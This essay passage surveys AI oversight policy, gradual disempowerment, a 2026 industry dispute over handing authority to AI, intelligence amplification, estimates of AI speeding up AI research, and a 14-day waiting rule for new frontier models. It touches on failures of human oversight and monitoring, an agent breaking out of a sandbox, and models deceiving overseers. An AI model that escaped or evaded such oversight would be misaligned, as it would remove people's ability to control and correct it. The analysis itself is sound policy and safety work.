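Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies, some of which banned fully automated decisions while others required people to have discretion or meaningful oversight. Green found that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because an official who approves each decision makes the system look safe and can take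 the blame when it fails.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it relied on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the oversight works, and the public could review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead. This process would be slow, and studies might not predict how tired officials behave after a year in the job. But an agency could keep checking by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its staff catch.

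Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out one of the most detailed oversight duties. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

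Article 14 requires much more than a signature on a form, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply good instructions and a stop button for a system whose overseers rarely disagree with it. Overseers may also lose the skill they need. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This check could still fail if both see the same convincing match first. In Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, by contrast, people decide without seeing the AI's answer.

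These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by October 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the delay did not change the oversight duty itself.

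### Treating person and AI as one system

All these rules assume that the person and the AI are separate, so that one can check the other. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) reject this assumption in *AI as Part of Self*. AI now influences what people notice and which options they consider before they start to deliberate, so it may already have shaped an overseer's view of the problem by the time they review a recommendation. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that safety has to come from "co-regulation", which means designing person and AI as a single system whose parts constrain each other.

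In this system, people would remain responsible for goals, values and interpretation, while the AI would recognise patterns and explore alternatives. It would have to justify its claims, show how uncertain it is and draw on varied sources. Gutoreva and colleagues object to delegation only when it is unstructured, meaning that the AI takes over the work of evaluating claims and nobody has planned what the person should do instead.

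They suggest measuring how closely the person and the AI are linked, using either the mutual information between their decisions or how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Mutual information is the number of bits that one series of decisions reveals about the other. On yes-or-no questions where each answer is equally common, it is one bit per decision whether the person always copies the AI, the person always does the opposite, or the AI has learned to copy the person. The measure can therefore detect a close link but not who is influencing whom. To find that out, researchers would have to change the AI's suggestions at random and see whether the person's decisions follow.

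*AI as Part of Self* is a position paper and does not test whether co-regulation makes anyone safer. Co-regulation fits an assistant that someone consults all day better than an agent that works alone for hours. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox needs external constraints, whatever its relationship with its user. Treating an AI as part of oneself could also make people less careful about where an idea came from, and the paper lists such misattribution as a possible failure.

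### Many people in charge, nobody in control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people as a whole could lose control over where society is going even if every AI system had an attentive user who really made the decisions. Their argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

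AI could replace people in each of these roles even if every system works as its user intends. A manager who replaces a department with AI fully controls the tool and may be acting sensibly, because competitors are doing the same. But once a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made media can make the changes seem normal. Each of these changes weakens one of the ways people could have corrected the others.

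This extends Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power from workers to citizens. It has a similar weakness, because institutions also serve people they don't need. Democracies support many people who can't work, and voters could tax AI companies while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this requires people to act before their influence fades and to accept a disadvantage that their competitors may avoid. The argument shows that controlling each tool doesn't guarantee control over the result, though it doesn't establish that people will fail to act in time.

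People could also lose control if they stop understanding what is going on. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". AI that explains finance or politics could help prevent this, if its users still want to understand and not just get an answer.

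### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over some decisions to AI. Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars are safer.

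The article also included earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he told an interviewer that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea of a handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take over from people. Ball said in a lecture that people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive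 Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An unnamed employee of an AI company expressed the same resignation in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), telling Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome".

Amodei replied on the day the Axios article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*), and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought that letting AI complete such tasks could save many lives, but that society might have to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors, or slow some deployments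 so that people could adapt to losing jobs.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans, such as "AI should be just a tool", "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and his company builds agents too. The harder cases lie between governing and completing a task. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Self-driving cars are a poor guide to this case. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and one can count them, but people disagree about what distribution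 is fair, so no statistics could show that the AI had done better. Handing over an economy could also be harder to reverse. A city can withdraw permission for driverless cars, but a society that no longer understood its economy would struggle to resume running it.

Amodei presented that economy as one possibility and did not recommend it, but The Straits Times observed that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours a handover. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

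On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, but not how long a model can act without anyone checking it. According to Constantin, the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

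Because the limits are relative to people, they could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Anything that made people better at understanding AI would then also allow companies to build more capable AI.

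## Would augmenting people first make advanced AI safer?

If people can control only AI they understand, raising human intelligence before building much more capable AI might make that AI safer. Writers on AI risk have debated this strategy since the 1990s, and at least one has become much more supportive of it. They often mean lasting changes to the brain or genome, which would take decades to have much effect. Existing AI tools take effect much faster, but they also help the people who build AI.

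### From Vinge to Muehlhauser

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. The routes he described included AI, biological improvement of the brain, and computer interfaces so close that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI, because researchers could build on what evolution has already solved in humans without first having to work out what a mind is.

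He did not conclude that augmentation was also safer. He worried that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. His argument that augmentation would be easier now looks weaker, because developers built today's language models by training them on what people have written, without first working out what a mind is.

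In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questioned Vinge's assumption. He doubted that enhancement would be easier than AI, or powerful enough to matter in time, because the brain did not evolve to be modified by its owner, whereas programmers can rewrite an AI. But he wasn't confident, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found an enhancement method that was easy, safe and powerful.

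In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, set out five considerations about whether amplification would improve the chances of safe AI.

| Consideration | Muehlhauser's view |
|---|---|
| Safe AI may require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while less able people could build unsafe AI by trial and error | Doubtful. People with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably build safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race |
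| Safety researchers could keep the technology to themselves | Very hard to do |
| Many people would adopt the technology, which would speed up science and economic growth | The most important consideration, and probably bad for safety |
| More intelligent people may also be more rational, so more of them would recognise the danger | Unconvinced, because IQ and rationality can come apart |
| The designers' understanding would matter more in AI development, relative to computing power | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome |

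Muehlhauser regretfully leaned towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance. He described these as quick thoughts and noted that Yudkowsky and other colleagues disagreed with some of them.

One reader objected to his framing of the first consideration. Even if a team with IQs of 150 could build safe AI, it might wrongly believe it had succeeded, and a more intelligent team might be less likely to make that mistake. This matters a great deal if people get only one attempt. But Muehlhauser's doubts about IQ and rationality apply here too, since a very intelligent team could still be overconfident.

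### The case for amplification

Benson-Tilsen (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes a much more favourable case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He asks whether HIA would raise or lower existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the risk that AI able to do almost any intellectual work would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

He starts with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the current level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This shifts the burden of proof, but Muehlhauser could reply that the danger comes from the change itself, because technology would advance faster than institutions could adapt, whatever level people started from.

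Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next, which injuring someone with a knife does not, and drawing usable power from nuclear material is harder than making it melt down. People who only want to build powerful AI can also try repeatedly and learn from each failure, while those who want it to be safe may not survive their first serious failure. They have to rely on theory and foresight, so extra intelligence should help them more.

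This argument depends on AI developers being limited mainly by something other than ideas, such as chips, so that augmenting people would do little to speed them up. If they are short of good researchers, augmentation would help both them and safety researchers, and the developers might build advanced AI before the safety work is done.

He also expects amplification to weaken the motive for building AGI. People who hope that AI will cure cancer would have less reason to take the risk if millions of brilliant scientists were already curing it. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI development. But companies would still build AI for profit, and governments would still want it for military power.

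The obvious objection is that some of these brilliant people would build dangerous AI faster. Benson-Tilsen calls it "valid" and makes several replies:

- If society directs so many able people into dangerous work, that is a central problem in itself, and solving it will also take intelligence.
- People who think that greater ability reliably makes the world worse should be trying to find out why, and few of them are.
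- More intelligent AI researchers would understand the danger more vividly, much as someone who understands how viruses spread recoils from a used needle.
- Researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large number of people who were obviously more able and better informed than they were.

The first reply works only if the newly intelligent people reform society before they, or others, build the AI. The second is about critics' sincerity, so it does not show that they are wrong. The third assumes that AI developers continue because they underestimate the danger, but some continue because they expect a competitor to go ahead anyway. Dario Amodei, for example, takes the risks seriously but rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Greater intelligence might help rivals negotiate a way out, but seeing the danger clearly is not enough.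 The fourth reply partly avoids this problem, since social pressure could also reach governments and investors.

Benson-Tilsen also answers Vinge's worry about an elite. If amplification were widely available, it would help the majority restrain a reckless minority, but if only a few people could get it, it might strengthen that minority.

According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky now sees intelligence amplification as a way to avoid the danger from AGI, perhaps the main one, provided people delay AGI first. This strategy relies on a delay but doesn't explain how to get one.

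The delay would have to be long. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can already select among their embryos with genetic scores, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would gain only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Genetic prediction has improved since, and editing genes or producing eggs and sperm from stem cells might one day allow much larger gains. But a child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052. Brain-computer interfaces could help adults sooner. In 2023 two teams used implants to convert brain activity into text for people who could no longer speak, at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. These devices restore a lost ability, and nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person a better scientist. Even an implant that did so would need years of trials before many healthy people could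 have it.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Whether amplification helps therefore depends partly on what else speeds up. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He reasoned that a ban on a profitable technology will probably fail somewhere, but people can still influence which technologies come first. For instance, a vaccine is much more useful if it exists before the biological weapon it protects against.

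Suppose that at present speed, researchers need 12 years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and companies need 10 years to build it. If everyone worked twice as fast, these times would fall to 6 and 5 years, so the safety work would still come too late. Governments would also have only 5 years to agree on rules instead of 10, and their procedures might not get any faster. If only the safety work sped up, by 25%, it would take 9.6 years and finish shortly before companies built the AI.

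Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing because it reduces many kinds of risk. Nielsen (2024) shows in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the list looks less reliable now. It also included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence, which Bostrom hoped would help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that such lists partly reflect the dangers people are worried about at the time.

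Augmentation is just as hard to classify. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive because they might put people on a more equal footing with AI. He has heard others call them "obviously" offensive because a company or government could use them to influence the wearer. He thinks existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials are clearly defensive, but that the long-term effects of new technologies are often hard to label. He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reassessing each line of work.

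Some AI safety researchers have applied the idea to the order in which AI overtakes people in different fields. They expect a field to pass through up to three periods, and chess has gone through all three. At first, people clearly outperform AI. A "cyborg period" follows, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Finally, AI does best by itself, and people add nothing or make the results worse.

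Cyborg periods could matter a great deal even if they are short, because human-AI teams would be more capable than people had ever been, and people would still be choosing the goals. People would also know more about advanced AI than earlier planners did. The order of the periods matters too. If AI helps people negotiate agreements or solve alignment before it can automate AI research, they will be better prepared for what comes next. If AI becomes highly persuasive first, a popular movement might come to see handing power to AI as a virtue.

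The researchers doubt that anyone can predict the order, so they put more weight on being able to correct course. They recommend that people in important fields practise working with AI before the critical period begins. Kees and janus's work with Loom was an early attempt to do this in alignment research. However, AI has already made great progress in programming, a large part of AI research.

### How much faster are AI researchers?

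In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI coding agents had sped up Anthropic's researchers. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and write, so their research can't have sped up by the same factor. Kwa began with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

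research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa put at a half. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa calls this researcher uplift. It means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. The table gives the results for an eightfold increase in code.

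| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster researchers must be coding | Share of time they now spend coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That speed frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller increase in speed is enough.

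Kwa rejects elasticities below 0.5 because he doubts that researchers code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. In Kwa's formula, that would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. The two models describe different kinds of work, so one may not apply to the other's case. It is also possible that much of Anthropic's new code adds little to its research.

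Overall progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing to the power of 0.45. With the same amount of computing, the overall speed-up is

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. On Greenblatt's figures, doubling the pace would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because a warning set to go off at a doubling wouldn't do so until more than 90% of coding was automated. Computing power is also tripling every year, which alone multiplies the effective research input by about 1.6.

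### Is the extra code worth having?

Kwa's main reservation is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial with programmers, those who finished tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, though the margin of error was wide. Researchers may also write code of little value, such as code that redoes a whole statistical analysis for a single check. Some may write more code simply because it has become fun.

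His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. Rush finds it plausible that researchers' speed has doubled but thinks no single measure can establish it. He argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. The table applies the two formulas under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up |
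|---|---|---|
| All the new code is as valuable as the old | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 | 1.90 |
| Kwa's central guess | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| The code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code (Rush) | 1.58 | 1.29 |

AI speeds up research in every row, so the disagreement is about how much. Rush is right that Kwa relies heavily on one number, which came from the company itself.

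METR later obtained better evidence by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

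This is higher than most of the estimates in the table, but uncertain. Lorica notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR has also begun to measure researcher uplift by experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Using one fixed task avoids the problem of people choosing different work when they have AI. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how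 either group would have done without AI, and one task can't represent all AI research.

The same tools can also speed up safety research, but they may help it less because AI is most useful where a program can check the result, such as whether a change speeds up training. It is much harder to check whether a model is deceiving people. Without a deliberate effort to prevent it, augmentation could therefore widen the gap between what AI can do and how well people understand it.

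### A 14-day wait

One way to counter this is to give new tools to safety researchers before giving them to the people who build more capable AI. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he announced a small experiment in which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during "the first 14 days after training" (quoted in Häggström, 2026).

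The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research immediately. If the company finished a frontier model every 90 days, safety researchers could always use the newest one, while capabilities researchers could use it for 76 of the 90 days. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 30 days.

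Capabilities research would continue during the wait, using the previous model. If the new model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the old one does, as in METR's pilot, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would take about eight days with the new one. The wait would therefore delay them by only about six days.

Three assessments estimate how much time such waits would gain if AI companies kept to them while AI was automating its own development.

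| Assessment | What the wait delays | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström | AI that Anthropic can no longer stop | 84 days | No estimate |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |

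Häggström multiplied 14 days by six future generations of models and assumed that nothing useful happens during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a smaller figure because it assumes research continues with the earlier model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives medians from very wide ranges. The last two assessments rely on modelling from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other.

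Lifland still considers the 14-day wait more useful than Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. In his modelling, that postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He also thinks practising the technique is useful.

The critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Amodei himself recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. Lifland favours pausing AI research to gain time for an international agreement, because he believes making superintelligence safe will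 take many years.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods would not provide that much time. A few months might be enough to test a model properly or improve a monitoring system, but would make no difference to a plan that depends on children not yet born.

The wait also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which models advance the frontier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside experts could similarly disagree with a company about when the 14 days should apply.

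Someone also has to decide which research is "aimed at improving" capabilities, which can be difficult. For example, researchers developed training on human preferences partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful as products. A team that used a new model to improve this kind of training could call the work either safety or capabilities research.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would be easier to check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model, and then wait a fixed number of days. The period might start at ten days and rise to 90. Until it ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing, unless the auditor allowed an exception for an emergency. Training could continue, partly so that developers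 would have no reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Under this rule, nobody would have to classify research projects, since all ordinary internal use would have to wait. But safety researchers could use the new model only for testing, not as an assistant in their other work, so they would lose the head start that Anthropic's version gives them.
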